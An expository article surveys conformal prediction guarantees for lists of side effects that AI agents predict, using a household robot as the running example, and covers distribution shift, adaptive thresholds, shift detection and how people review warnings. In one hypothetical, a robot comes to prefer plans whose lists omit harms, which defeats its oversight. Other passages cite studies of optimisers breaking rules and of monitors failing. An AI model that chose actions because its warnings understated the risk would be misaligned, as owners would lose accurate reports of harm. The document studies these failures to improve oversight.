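If the right actions in a four-step task score 0.10, 0.05, 0.62 and 0.30, the task's score is the highest of these, 0.62. All four sets contain the right action exactly when the threshold is at least 0.62. The robot can therefore build each set as it reaches that step, without knowing what comes later. Since the theorem now applies to whole tasks, the steps within a task can depend on each other in any way. But labelling takes longer. Ren and colleagues needed about four hours to label 400 sequences, more than twice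 as long as for 400 single steps.

In the calibration sequences, the robot has taken the right action at every earlier step. A wrong action could lead to situations that the calibration set doesn't contain, but the proof still holds. As long as each prediction set contains the right action, the robot takes it, either alone or with a person's help, and so stays on the kind of sequence used for calibration. Once a prediction set omits the right action, the robot may encounter other kinds of sequences, but the task already counts as a failure, and the threshold limits how often such failures happen.

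Tasks with several acceptable actions need the further assumption that the person helping the robot always picks the acceptable action the model rates highest. Ren and colleagues calibrate on the sequence that follows from this choice at each step, so the robot shows the options in order of rating and asks for the first acceptable one. Someone who picks the third option because they prefer it could lead the robot into a sequence that the calibration doesn't cover.

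Task length matters too. Suppose an owner calibrates on four-step tasks, with a 90% target for the whole task, and then gives the robot twelve-step tasks. If the steps are independent and equally difficult, all twelve sets contain the right action only 73% of the time (0.9³).

An operator could calibrate lists of side effects in the same way, by giving each task the score of its worst-scoring true effect at any step. KnowNo's argument that the robot stays on its path is harder to transfer. During calibration, the robot would probably carry out every step so that annotators could record the effects. In use, the owner reads the lists and cancels some steps, which changes what the robot does next. If the owner stops it from mopping under the cupboard, it may sweep there instead, and the calibration tasks may include no sweeping. The operator could also let owners review the lists during calibration,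 but their decisions would depend on the lists, and the lists depend on the threshold, which the operator has not yet set.

### A robot that prefers short lists

The most direct violation comes from using the lists as intended, to choose between plans. A robot might favour plans with few listed side effects, but a list may be short because the plan is harmless or because the model omitted a harm.

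Suppose every action has ten true side effects. The lists contain 98% of them for ordinary actions, such as mopping, but only 18% for unusual actions, such as cleaning the floor with a steam hose. In the calibration set, 90% of the actions are ordinary, so average recall is

0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.90.

The lists meet a 90% target on average. But the robot sees about ten side effects for an ordinary action and about two for an unusual one, so the unusual actions look much safer. If it comes to choose them half the time, average recall becomes

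0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.58.

The model, the threshold and the recall for each kind of action are all the same as before.

| Share of unusual actions | Average recall | True effects listed per action | True effects missing per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (as in calibration) | 90% | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 78% | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 58% | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| 75% | 38% | 3.8 | 6.2 |

Each action still has ten side effects, but the average number listed falls from 9.0 to 5.8. The owner could easily misread this drop as a sign that the robot has learned to cause less disruption.

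The same problem can arise without any unusual actions. Suppose the robot has ten ordinary plans for a task, all of which would wet a cable, and each plan's list independently has a 90% chance of including that side effect. The robot picks a plan whose list omits it, if there is one. The chance that at least one of the ten lists omits it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so the chosen plan's list includes it only about 35% of the time, compared with 90% for all lists. The more plans the robot searches, the more likely it is to find a list with an omission. With two plans instead of ten, the chosen plan's list would include the wet cable 81% of the time.

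Statisticians have studied a similar problem, in which an analyst computes many prediction sets but uses only the informative ones, such as those that are small enough. Gazin, Heller and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control*, measure the resulting error with the false coverage rate, the expected share of the selected sets that miss the truth. If 10 of 100 sets miss the truth and the analyst keeps 20 small ones that include 8 of those 10, 40% of the selected sets miss it. Their procedures keep the false coverage rate within a chosen limit. Solomon, Roquain and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach*, look for the most powerful procedure that does this. Neither method is designed for a robot whose selected action changes the next situation it faces.

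Selection also affects the robot's records. If the owner cancels an action, nobody observes its side effects, so the log contains only actions that looked acceptable. Nobody can use it to check how good the lists were for the cancelled actions. If the owner later relaxes the rules for approval, the robot will start taking actions that its log doesn't cover.

### The theory of feedback loops

Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, extended conformal prediction to cases where a model's past data influence which inputs it receives next. In their main example, an engineer measures how brightly some proteins glow, trains a model on the results, and uses it to design a brighter protein. They call this setting feedback covariate shift and define it with three conditions.

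1. The past cases are independent draws from one distribution.
2. The new case comes from a different distribution, which depends on the past cases.
3. The relationship between a case and its outcome doesn't change.

The third condition is reasonable for proteins, because a protein's brightness doesn't depend on who designed it. For the robot, a case would be a planned action and its surroundings, and the outcome would be the action's side effects. The condition means that the same action in the same surroundings is equally likely to wet a cable whether the robot chose it for its short list or the owner ordered it.

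Ordinary covariate shift also allows the new case to come from a different distribution, but the new case must be independent of the past data. Fannjiang and colleagues show that splitting the data reduces feedback to this simpler problem. If one part trains the model that chooses new cases and a separate part calibrates the threshold, the calibration data don't affect the choice. They would affect it if a robot chose actions by comparing the lengths of its lists, because the threshold determines those lengths. The robot could avoid this by comparing the model's raw ratings instead, although its preferences would still change the mix of actions.

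The method weights each past case by the probability that the agent would choose such a case, divided by the probability that the original sampling would produce it. This requires knowing both probabilities. Protein designers often know them because they wrote the sampling program. The original sampling must also have been able to produce any case the agent might choose, so no weighting of kitchen records can cover a steam hose that never appears in them.

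Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on all 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein, using designs that favoured high predicted brightness to varying degrees. Coverage exceeded the 90% target by at most 2.4 percentage points. But the more strongly the designs favoured high predictions, the wider the prediction intervals became. When that preference was strongest and there was little training data, many intervals included every brightness in the dataset. The equivalent for side effects would be a list of every candidate the model can generate.

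An agent usually goes through this loop many times, with each result influencing the next choice. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) prove in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* that a conformal guarantee is theoretically possible even then. Ordinary conformal prediction treats the new case as equally likely to have any rank among the scores. The general version weights each case's score by how likely that case was to come last in the sequence. With exchangeable data, all the weights are equal, so the general version reduces to the ordinary method.

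In its general form, the calculation requires the probability of every ordering of the cases. With 199 past tasks and one new one, the number of orderings has 375 digits, and the operator would also need to know the full probability distribution of the data. The calculation is much easier under feedback covariate shift, where the relationship between cases and outcomes never changes. That relationship cancels out of the formula, leaving only the probabilities with which the agent made its choices. Prinster and colleagues then approximate the weights using only the last few rounds.

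In one experiment, a neural network helped to design fluorescent proteins over ten rounds. Ordinary conformal prediction and the correction for a single round both lost coverage, while the new method maintained it when it used the last three or four rounds. In another experiment, a model chose which data to label next, and the method maintained coverage over 70 rounds. The protein experiment occasionally produced infinitely wide intervals, which are valid but uninformative. Prinster and colleagues see a basic conflict between control, which changes things, and statistics, which requires consistency.

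Few household robots would meet these conditions. The planner would have to choose actions at random with known probabilities. A planner that always takes the plan with the shortest list of side effects instead gives that plan a probability of 1 and every other plan 0. Records of the other plans then have no weight, which may leave the operator with hardly any relevant cases.

The weighted guarantee also applies only to a fixed policy (a rule for choosing actions). An operator might try cautious, normal and bold settings and pick the boldest one whose lists still look reliable. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, warn that using prediction sets to select a policy "nullifies coverage guarantees", because the calculation ignores how the chosen policy depends on the calibration data. The selection also favours policies whose risk the data happen to understate.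 The paper instead proposes calibrating how far a new policy may depart from one already known to be safe.

In one of their experiments, a small language model proposed improvements to artificial sequences that imitate a problem in molecular engineering. The researchers first trained it on examples that led to better sequences, then repeatedly retrained it on the results of its own proposals. With no limit on how much the model could change, the share of proposals that broke the problem's rules quickly rose to over 80%. The model was optimizing for the objective, and its early data contained little information about the risks of the sequences it moved towards.

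### People and other agents who adapt

People may change their behaviour once a robot gives reliable warnings. An owner who used to pick up cables before the robot mopped may start leaving them on the floor, expecting the list to mention them. The same instruction, "mop the kitchen", then leads to wet cables more often. If the description given to the model leaves out the cables, the relationship between cases and outcomes has changed. Methods for feedback covariate shift require that relationship to stay the same, so they don't apply either.

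Some people may also have a reason to influence the lists. If a cleaning company is paid only for jobs the owner approves, its staff could learn which descriptions produce short lists. If they wrote "refresh the floor" instead of "clean the floor with solvent", the model might leave fumes off the list even though the job would still produce them. How often people would do this is unknown.

Other AI agents can affect the scores even if the task and its effects stay the same. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated four small open models from 2024 on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. Coverage fell from 90% to 74% when the models first read messages from other agents that all supported the same wrong answer, and rose to about 94% when the messages all supported the right answer. The questions stayed the same, so reweighting them couldn't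 have corrected the drop in coverage.

A household robot that works with other agents could face the same problem. Suppose its model rated possible side effects without input from other agents during calibration, but in use it first reads a message in which a planning agent calls the action harmless. The model might then rate the wet cable lower and leave it off the list, although nothing in the kitchen has changed. The calibration tasks would need to include such messages, with the same mix of right and wrong judgements as in use.

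## How much of the guarantee can be recovered after a shift?

A small shift may weaken the guarantee only slightly, even if the operator does nothing. After a large shift, the operator has to change the threshold, and every known way to do this requires some information about the new tasks.

### How much recall a shift can cost

Statisticians often measure a shift by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between two distributions. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same case. In the earlier example of a robot that prefers short lists, unusual actions rose from 10% to 50% of all actions. If nothing else changed, no event's probability changed by more than that, so the distance is 0.4.

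If the new task is independent of the calibration tasks, its expected miss rate rises by at most this distance. For example, if unusual actions replace 40 ordinary ones out of 100, then at worst the lists for those 40 go from missing nothing to missing everything, which adds 0.4 to the average miss rate. A guarantee of 90% recall therefore falls to 50%. Actual recall in the example was higher, at 58%, because the lists contained only 98% of the effects of ordinary actions to begin with and still contained 18% of the effects of unusual ones.

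The calculation is easy here because the example gives both mixes. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) states the same bound for coverage, but calls estimating the distance impractical without knowing the probability densities of the old and new cases. An owner with only a few hundred written task descriptions doesn't know those densities.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a bound that also covers cases that depend on one another. Let Z be the whole sequence of n calibration cases and the new case, and let Zⁱ be the same sequence after the new case and the i-th case trade places. Then

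coverage ≥ 1 − α − (1/(n+1)) · Σ d(Z, Zⁱ),

where d is the total variation distance and the sum runs over the n calibration cases. If the cases are exchangeable, no swap changes the distribution, every distance is zero and the usual guarantee returns. The bound concerns coverage, but it applies to average recall if the annotators mark one effect at random from each reference list.

For independent cases, each swap changes two positions in the sequence, so the distance between the original and swapped sequences can be almost twice the distance D between one old case and the new one. The exact limit is 2D − D². With D = 0.4, this is 0.64, and the general bound guarantees only about 26%, while the simpler argument guarantees 50%. The advantage of the general bound is that it holds even if the robot's choice of task depends on the calibration data.

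Both bounds are often too pessimistic because they count changes that don't matter. If all the old kitchens had white tiles and the robot moves to one with blue tiles, the distance between the cases is 1, yet the model may rank side effects as well as before. Barber and colleagues therefore prove a version that compares only the scores. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives bounds that are generally tighter than that version. They use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap at any threshold between the shares of old and new scores below it. In the two-kinds example, the share below the threshold in use fell from 90% to 58%. If no other threshold has a wider gap, the distance is 0.32, which equals the recall lost. But measuring this distance requires scores of true effects on new tasks, and an operator who has enough of those can recalibrate instead.

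All these bounds subtract a fixed amount from coverage, which matters most for strict targets. A distance of 0.05 could raise an error rate from 10% to 15%, or from 1% to 6%. A strict limit on missed severe effects is therefore the first to stop being useful. If the new task bears no resemblance to the old ones, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions, as Barber and colleagues point out.

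### Trusting recent tasks more

If a household changes slowly, last week's tasks predict the next one better than last year's do. Barber and colleagues therefore give each calibration case a weight between 0 and 1. The operator fixes these weights before seeing the data. The new case has a weight of 1 and an infinite score, and the threshold is the weighted quantile of all the scores. Each swap distance then weakens the guarantee in proportion to its case's weight, so old cases that differ greatly from the new one have little effect if their weights are small.

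A simple choice is to multiply the weight by 0.99 for each step back in time. If the cases are independent and the distance from the new case grows by at most 0.0001 with every step, coverage falls short by at most 2 × 0.0001/(1 − 0.99), or two percentage points. After a sudden change, coverage falls short by at most 0.99ᵏ, where k is the number of cases since the change. This limit is 37 percentage points after 100 cases and 5 after 300.

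Barber and colleagues tested these weights on 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of the values and the weighted version 89.0%, with intervals about 7% wider. When they shuffled the records, which makes them exchangeable, the ordinary method covered 89.9%, so the drift in the data explains the lower coverage.

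Old records eventually count for almost nothing, which limits how low the target error rate can be. With a factor of 0.99, the weights never add up to more than 100, however long the robot has worked. The infinite score therefore always has at least 1% of the total weight, so a target error rate below 1% always produces an infinite threshold. An owner who wants a stricter limit for dangerous effects has to use a factor closer to 1, which makes the method slower to react to a shift.

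### Reweighting by likelihood

Weighting past cases by age is crude if the operator knows which kinds of task have become more common. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) instead weights each past case by its likelihood ratio, the probability of such a case now divided by its probability during calibration. If the ratios are correct, this restores the full coverage guarantee.

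Suppose the owner has 200 calibration tasks from the two-kinds example, 180 ordinary and 20 unusual. Each ordinary task gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each unusual task gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. Both groups then have a total weight of 100, which matches the new half-and-half mix.

The 20 unusual tasks now carry half the weight, so chance has more influence on the threshold. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

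(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 200² / 555.6 = 72.

The threshold is about as variable as one computed from 72 unweighted tasks. Some guarantees for the threshold in use are more pessimistic because they depend on the largest weight. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example where the largest weight is 21 and nearly all the others are close to 1. In that example, such bounds effectively divide the size of the calibration set by 21. With a largest weight of 5, they would reduce the owner's 200 tasks to an effective 40.

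Angelopoulos and colleagues also extend conformal risk control to distribution shift, so the owner can reweight the miss rate directly. At the old threshold, the weighted miss rate is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.42, which matches the drop to 58% recall. Meeting a 10% limit is harder, because even if the lists missed nothing for ordinary actions, they could miss at most about 15% of the effects of unusual actions, down from 82%. The 15% figure includes the worst-case term for a new unusual task. Reweighting will loosen the threshold enough to meet the limit if the model generates enough of those effects.

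Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections. They simulated a shift by resampling the test cases with known weights, and repeated the experiment 5,000 times with a 90% coverage target.

| Test | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| No shift, ordinary method | 90.2% |
| Shift, ordinary method | 82.2% |
| Shift, true weights | 90.8% |
| Shift, estimated weights | 91.0% |

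Coverage varied more between trials with weights than without, and the smaller effective sample size fully accounted for the difference.

To estimate the weights, they trained a classifier to distinguish old cases from new ones. If the classifier assigns a case a probability p of being new, the case's weight is p/(1 − p). This method needs descriptions of the new cases, but not their answers. That suits a robot's owner, who will have descriptions of new tasks long before anyone has inspected their side effects.

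But the noise data had only five measured properties per case, and a description of a kitchen has far more. A classifier might separate old and new descriptions perfectly by an irrelevant detail, such as different wording from a new camera. It would then give the new tasks a probability of 1, which would make their weights infinite. One of the two classifiers in the noise experiment gave a probability of 1 to about 2% of cases, so Tibshirani and colleagues capped its probabilities at 0.99.

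Reweighting also doesn't help after the switch from water to solvent if the descriptions don't mention the switch, because the classifier then detects no difference and all the weights stay close to 1.

### When the new mix is unknown

An owner may expect more unusual actions without knowing how many. If the robot can recognise an unusual action before carrying it out, using separate thresholds for ordinary and unusual actions solves the problem. When average recall is at least 90% for each kind, it is at least 90% for any mix of the two, so the owner doesn't have to estimate likelihood ratios.

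If the robot can't tell the kinds apart, the operator can prepare for the worst mix, which here is all unusual actions. The operator then sets the threshold using only the 20 unusual tasks, whose average miss rate must be at most 5.5% to meet a 10% limit. This makes the lists for ordinary actions longer than necessary, and the owner has to read the extra entries every time.

Barber and colleagues describe a more general approach that Cauchois and others proposed in 2020. The operator assumes a limit on how far the new distribution can be from the old one, measured by an f-divergence (a family of measures that includes total variation), and sets the threshold for the worst distribution within that limit. To keep 90% coverage after any shift of up to 0.05 in total variation, the operator calibrates for 95%. A shift of 0.4 would require calibrating for 130%, which is impossible, so the only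 safe list would include every possible candidate. The operator has to choose the limit in advance, usually with no data on how large the shift will be.

In *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) avoid the worst case by estimating the mix of groups. They train a classifier on cases from several known groups, such as different kinds of task. For a new case, the classifier gives the probability of each group, and the method weights the groups' calibration scores by those probabilities.

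For example, suppose the classifier gives a new action an equal chance of being ordinary or unusual. With a 90% target and one marked effect per task, the threshold q must satisfy

0.5 × (ordinary scores up to q)/181 + 0.5 × (unusual scores up to q)/21 ≥ 0.9.

Even if all 180 ordinary scores are below q, at least 17 of the 20 unusual ones must also be below q. For an action that is almost certainly ordinary, the unusual scores hardly count, so the list can be shorter.

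The coverage guarantee holds if the classifier's probabilities are exactly right. Wang and colleagues also prove it under weaker conditions. In one version, the classifier's probabilities, averaged over a batch of new cases, only have to match the true mix of groups in each environment where the system might work. An operator could check this on test environments with a known mix. But every new environment must still be a mix of known groups, so this version doesn't help a robot that is working in a workshop for the first time.

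When no group labels exist, Wang and colleagues weight calibration cases by how similar their numerical representations are to the new case's, and discard the least similar ones. They support this version with experiments rather than a theorem. In tests on detecting false answers from language models, the share that a standard threshold caught varied widely across environments, while the share that the reweighted threshold caught stayed close to the target.

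*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors* (Ulmer, Zerva and Martins, 2024) also uses similarity, in this case to choose which words a model may write next. At each word, the method looks up the 100 most similar earlier positions and weights their scores by closeness. In translation tests with small models, the sets contained the reference word 83% to 91% of the time and included 16% to 38% of the vocabulary on average. An older conformal method's sets included at least 94% of the vocabulary. However, the new method's weights depend on the data, while the proof by Barber and colleagues assumes weights that don't. Ulmer and colleagues note that the remaining loss of coverage is hard to estimate or bound.

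Similarity could also help a robot's owner, because records of mopping near electrical equipment are more relevant to a workshop than records of dusting are. It won't help with hazards hidden from view.

### Learning from each mistake

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, requires no knowledge of how the tasks have changed. It makes the prediction sets larger after errors and smaller after successes. Gibbs and Candès adjust the error rate used to compute the threshold, but an operator can also adjust the threshold itself. For lists of side effects, the rule could be

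new threshold = old threshold + γ × (miss rate on the last task − α),

where γ is the step size. Take α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05. In the kitchen, the list at a threshold of 0.71 had a miss rate of 0.4, so the threshold rises by 0.015, to 0.725. After a complete list, it falls by 0.005. A list that misses everything raises it by 0.045, which nine complete lists then cancel. The threshold can therefore settle only where the average miss rate is 10%.

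Adding up the changes over T tasks shows how close the average gets:

average miss rate − α = (final threshold − first threshold)/(γT).

If the threshold stays between 0 and 1, the average after T tasks is within 1/(γT) of the target. With γ = 0.05, that is two percentage points after 1,000 tasks. The bound follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds whatever order the tasks come in and however much they change.

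The result holds only for the long-run average and guarantees nothing about the next task. The robot could produce complete lists for 900 ordinary tasks and empty ones for 100 dangerous tasks and still meet the target. After a shift, the lists will be too short for some time because the threshold moves only in small steps. A larger step size lets the threshold adjust faster but makes the length of the lists vary more.

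The arithmetic also assumes that a high enough threshold stops the misses. This is true in ordinary classification, because the set eventually contains every class. But if a model never generates 30% of the side effects, it will keep missing them even at the maximum threshold, and the average will stay above the target.

### What happened in Kotte's tests

In a single-author preprint, Kotte compared fixed and adaptive thresholds on open language models from 2024 and 2025. The system answers only if its confidence is high enough, and a run counts as a violation if the average loss among the answers given exceeds the limit.

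Kotte simulated gradual change by calibrating on the first 60% of a dataset and testing on the last 40%. Fixed thresholds violated the limit in 15 of 25 runs (60%), and adaptive thresholds did so in 1 (4%). In another test, Kotte included difficult cases up to three times as often. Violations rose from 8% to 56% with fixed thresholds but stayed below 12% with adaptive thresholds.

The results were much worse when the test cases came from a different dataset. The system calibrated on news articles, then extracted names from social media or Wikipedia, or it calibrated on trivia, then answered questions from Google searches. Fixed thresholds violated a 10% limit in 14 of 16 runs. Adaptive thresholds also violated it in 14 of 16 runs at each of seven step sizes between 0.001 and 0.1. In the few runs that met the limit, the system withheld nearly all its answers.

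Much of this failure was unavoidable. The models' average loss on the new datasets was between 40% and 84%, so no threshold could have met a 10% limit without withholding a large share of the answers. The adaptive rule also controls the average loss over all answers, counting withheld ones as zero loss, so the average loss among the answers given can exceed the limit even when the rule works as intended.

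There is also reason to doubt the adaptive results. Kotte's system answers when its confidence is at or above a threshold, so it should raise the threshold after errors. The update rule in the preprint lowers it instead, which would make the system answer more often. The reported figures are consistent with the experiments having used this rule. In half of the 16 runs, the adaptive system withheld at most 10% of its answers, although the average loss on the answers it gave was between 43% and 73%. If the experiments did use the printed rule, they are not a fair test of adaptive conformal inference, and the improvement from 60% to 4% is also uncertain. Kotte plans to release the code on publication, which should show which rule was used.

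### Misses that nobody reports

Adaptive methods require the miss rate on each task. When a system predicts electricity demand, the true value arrives soon afterwards. But a side effect missing from a robot's list may be discovered late, like the thawed food, or never, like the wet cable behind the cupboard.

If the program counts a task as a success whenever nobody reports a missed effect, it will shorten the lists. Suppose nobody reports a missed effect during 100 tasks. With the step size above, the threshold falls by 0.5, from 0.71 to 0.21. In the kitchen example, the list then contains only the slippery floor, and recall is 0.2.

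Even with regular reports, the true miss rate can stay above the target. The rule brings the *reported* miss rate to 10%, but the true rate settles at about 20% if the owner notices half of the missed effects, and at about 30% if the owner notices a third.

Actions that the owner cancels create another gap, because they produce no side effects to observe. Kotte proves that if a system learns its loss only on the answers it gives, no procedure that sometimes answers can guarantee a limit on that loss under every possible shift. A guarantee becomes possible if the system also gets feedback on the answers it withholds. Kotte built a monitor that uses this feedback and withholds an answer whenever the evidence is insufficient. It had no violations on the same 16 runs, and on easier data it still gave 65% to 97% of the answers. A robot would similarly need to learn what side effects its cancelled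 actions would have had, and only a good simulator could supply that information.

A safer version of the adaptive rule updates only after a thorough inspection, not when no one has reported a problem. The operator picks tasks for inspection at random, so the sample isn't biased towards obvious accidents. But the rule then adapts slowly. If the operator inspects one task in twenty, 1,000 tasks provide only 50 updates. With a step size γ of 0.05, the average miss rate on inspected tasks is then guaranteed only to be within 40 percentage points of the target. A step size of 0.5 reduces this to four points, but a single list that misses every side effect then raises the threshold by 0.45.

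### Noticing a shift

Random inspections may be more useful for detecting a shift than for adjusting the threshold after every task. Barber and colleagues mention tests that check exchangeability as the data arrive. A related test can check the miss rate directly, using imaginary bets against the guarantee. Kotte's monitor works similarly.

The operator starts with a capital of 1. After each inspected task, the program multiplies the capital by

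1 + 2 × (miss rate − 0.10).

If the true average miss rate is at most 10%, the capital doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The operator can therefore check the capital after every inspection and raise an alarm if it reaches 20.

In the two-kinds example, an ordinary action multiplies the capital by 0.84 and an unusual one by 2.44. With the original mix of 90% ordinary and 10% unusual actions, the average multiplier is 1. When half the actions are unusual, the capital roughly doubles every two inspections and reaches 20 after about nine. After 100 inspections with the original mix, the capital would typically have shrunk to about 0.001, and the alarm would then come about 27 inspections after the shift. Restarting the test now and then makes the alarm come sooner but causes more false alarms.

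At one inspection per twenty tasks, nine inspections take about 180 tasks, so the operator should also watch for signs of a shift that don't require reference lists. If Tibshirani and colleagues' classifier distinguishes recent descriptions from the calibration ones better than chance on cases it wasn't trained on, the inputs have changed. A drop in the average length of the lists is another sign, as with the robot that preferred short lists. Neither sign proves that recall has fallen, and neither would reveal a new cleaning product that the descriptions don't mention. But both are easy to check and can trigger extra inspections.

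### Recalibrating after an alarm

The operator can reuse the old reference lists after a change of model or prompt, but a new environment or tool requires new tasks with new lists.

Suppose the owner keeps 199 old tasks along with 20 new ones, and the total variation distance between the old and new distributions is 0.4. If all the tasks are independent, Barber and colleagues' weighted bound gives a limit on how much the old tasks could reduce coverage.

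| Weight of each old task | Largest possible loss of coverage | Lowest error rate that gives a finite threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 points | 0.5% |
| 0.05 | 21 points | 3.2% |
| 0 | none | 4.8% |

For a 90% target, the 20 new tasks are enough, and the operator should drop the old ones. For a 99% target, 20 are too few. Adding the old tasks at full weight would produce a finite threshold, but coverage could fall short by 58 points, which would make the guarantee worthless. The operator has to collect more new tasks. Until then, the program can show every effect the model generates, whatever its score, or the robot can avoid the new kind of action.

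Before collecting data, the operator can inspect a few tasks in the new environment to check whether the target is achievable, as Kotte advises for any new domain.

If the robot chooses plans by the length of their lists, recalibration also changes its choices. In the two-kinds example, a looser threshold would make the lists for unusual actions longer, and the robot might switch to a third kind of action whose effects the model describes even less completely. The operator would then have to recalibrate again, and there is no general reason to expect the process to settle.

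## What is the guarantee worth when deciding whether to act?

A list of side effects prevents harm only if someone reads it and changes the plan. The robot's owner wants fewer accidents with wet cables, and a guarantee about recall only indirectly affects how many happen.

### From recall to harm

Suppose 5% of a robot's planned actions would have a severe effect, and the lists name 90% of these effects. The 90% has to be the recall for severe effects, because overall recall can be high even when recall for severe effects is low. If a reviewer cancels every action with a severe effect on its list, only the unlisted 10% get through, so 0.5% of planned actions still cause a severe effect. If the reviewer notices only 80% of the listed severe effects, the review stops 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the harmful actions, and 1.4% of planned actions still cause a severe effect.

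In general, let s be the share of actions with a severe effect, r the recall for those effects, and v the share of listed severe effects that lead the reviewer to cancel. Then

share of planned actions that still cause harm = s · (1 − r·v),

assuming the reviewer never spots an unlisted effect without help.

| Recall for severe effects | Reviewer acts on | Actions that still cause harm |
|---|---|---|
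| No list | – | 5.0% |
| 90% | 100% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 80% | 1.4% |
| 99% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 99% | 60% | 2.0% |

If a reviewer overlooks a fifth of the listed effects, 1% of actions are still harmful even with a perfect list, so no recall target can bring the rate below 1%.

A higher recall target can increase harm, because the looser threshold also adds more false entries to the list. In this example, raising recall from 90% to 99% reduces harm only if the reviewer still acts on at least 73% of the listed effects.

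How much a list's length matters depends on the reader. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) contrasts two simplified readers of prediction sets, an expert who always finds the right answer if the set contains it and a guesser who picks an entry at random. Most reviewers of side effects are probably somewhere in between. With a ten-entry list and 90% recall, a reviewer who reads ten random entries and then stops would see 90% of the severe effects. With a forty-entry list and 99% recall, the same reviewer would see about 25%.

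Listing the most severe side effects first would help, but a conformal set alone doesn't rank them by severity. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that such a set also doesn't show which members are more credible.

### How carefully people check

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject actions that software agents proposed. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, but the agent attaches a file built from raw invoice rows. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces and made twelve decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

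Volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests with a conventional approval prompt, 32.5% with a log of everything the agent had done, and 24.2% with a short statement of the action's combined consequence. The log and the statement contained the same facts. After adjustment, the approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the statement than with the log, but this difference could be due to chance (95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher).

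Even with a correct description of the consequence on the screen, volunteers stopped only about 76% of the unsafe actions, close to the 80% in the example. But half of the requests in the study were unsafe, and people may well be less alert when dangers are rare.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent. In each session, researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

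Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was announcing that this classifier would replace most prompts, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. But if owners read lists of side effects as carelessly as testers read prompts late in a session, a list with 90% recall would reduce harm only from 5% to 4.8%.

Permission prompts usually show a command, which may be hard to interpret. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. A list of side effects would help with uninformative prompts, but it would also give people more to read.

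Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 clinicians who received over a million computer reminders about recommended care. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

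Other evidence is less clear. Acceptance of newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time, and Ancker and colleagues cite a systematic review that found no relationship between how many alerts clinicians received and the share they overrode. The finding about repeats matters for household robots, because nearly every list for mopping will contain "slippery floor". A program could show such familiar entries separately, so that the owner notices an unusual one such as "wet cable".

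Lists that vary in length may also help. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), 450 people answered questions with a conformal set, a set of fixed size or no set. Both kinds of set contained the right answer equally often, but people were more accurate with the conformal sets. These were smaller on average, and their size indicated how uncertain the model was. Each question had one right answer, so the result may not apply to lists where every entry could be true.

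### When the agent reads the prediction

An agent could check its own predicted side effects and change its plan without involving a person. It may still fail to act on a correct warning, even though it doesn't get tired.

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a "world model", a language model that predicts an action's consequences and rates their risk. They compared agents that had no predictions, agents that could request a prediction, and agents whose actions had to pass a check based on the predictions. If the check blocked an action, the agent had to propose another. The tests covered digital office work and simulated household tasks.

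The table compares agents without predictions to agents with the compulsory check. Safety and completion scores for office work run from 0 to 100. For household work, the table gives the share of tasks the agent completed with confirmed safety.

| Model | Office safety | Office completion | Safe household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
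| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The compulsory check improved safety for all four models in office work but for only one in household tasks. It also meant processing about six times as much text in office work and three times as much in household tasks.

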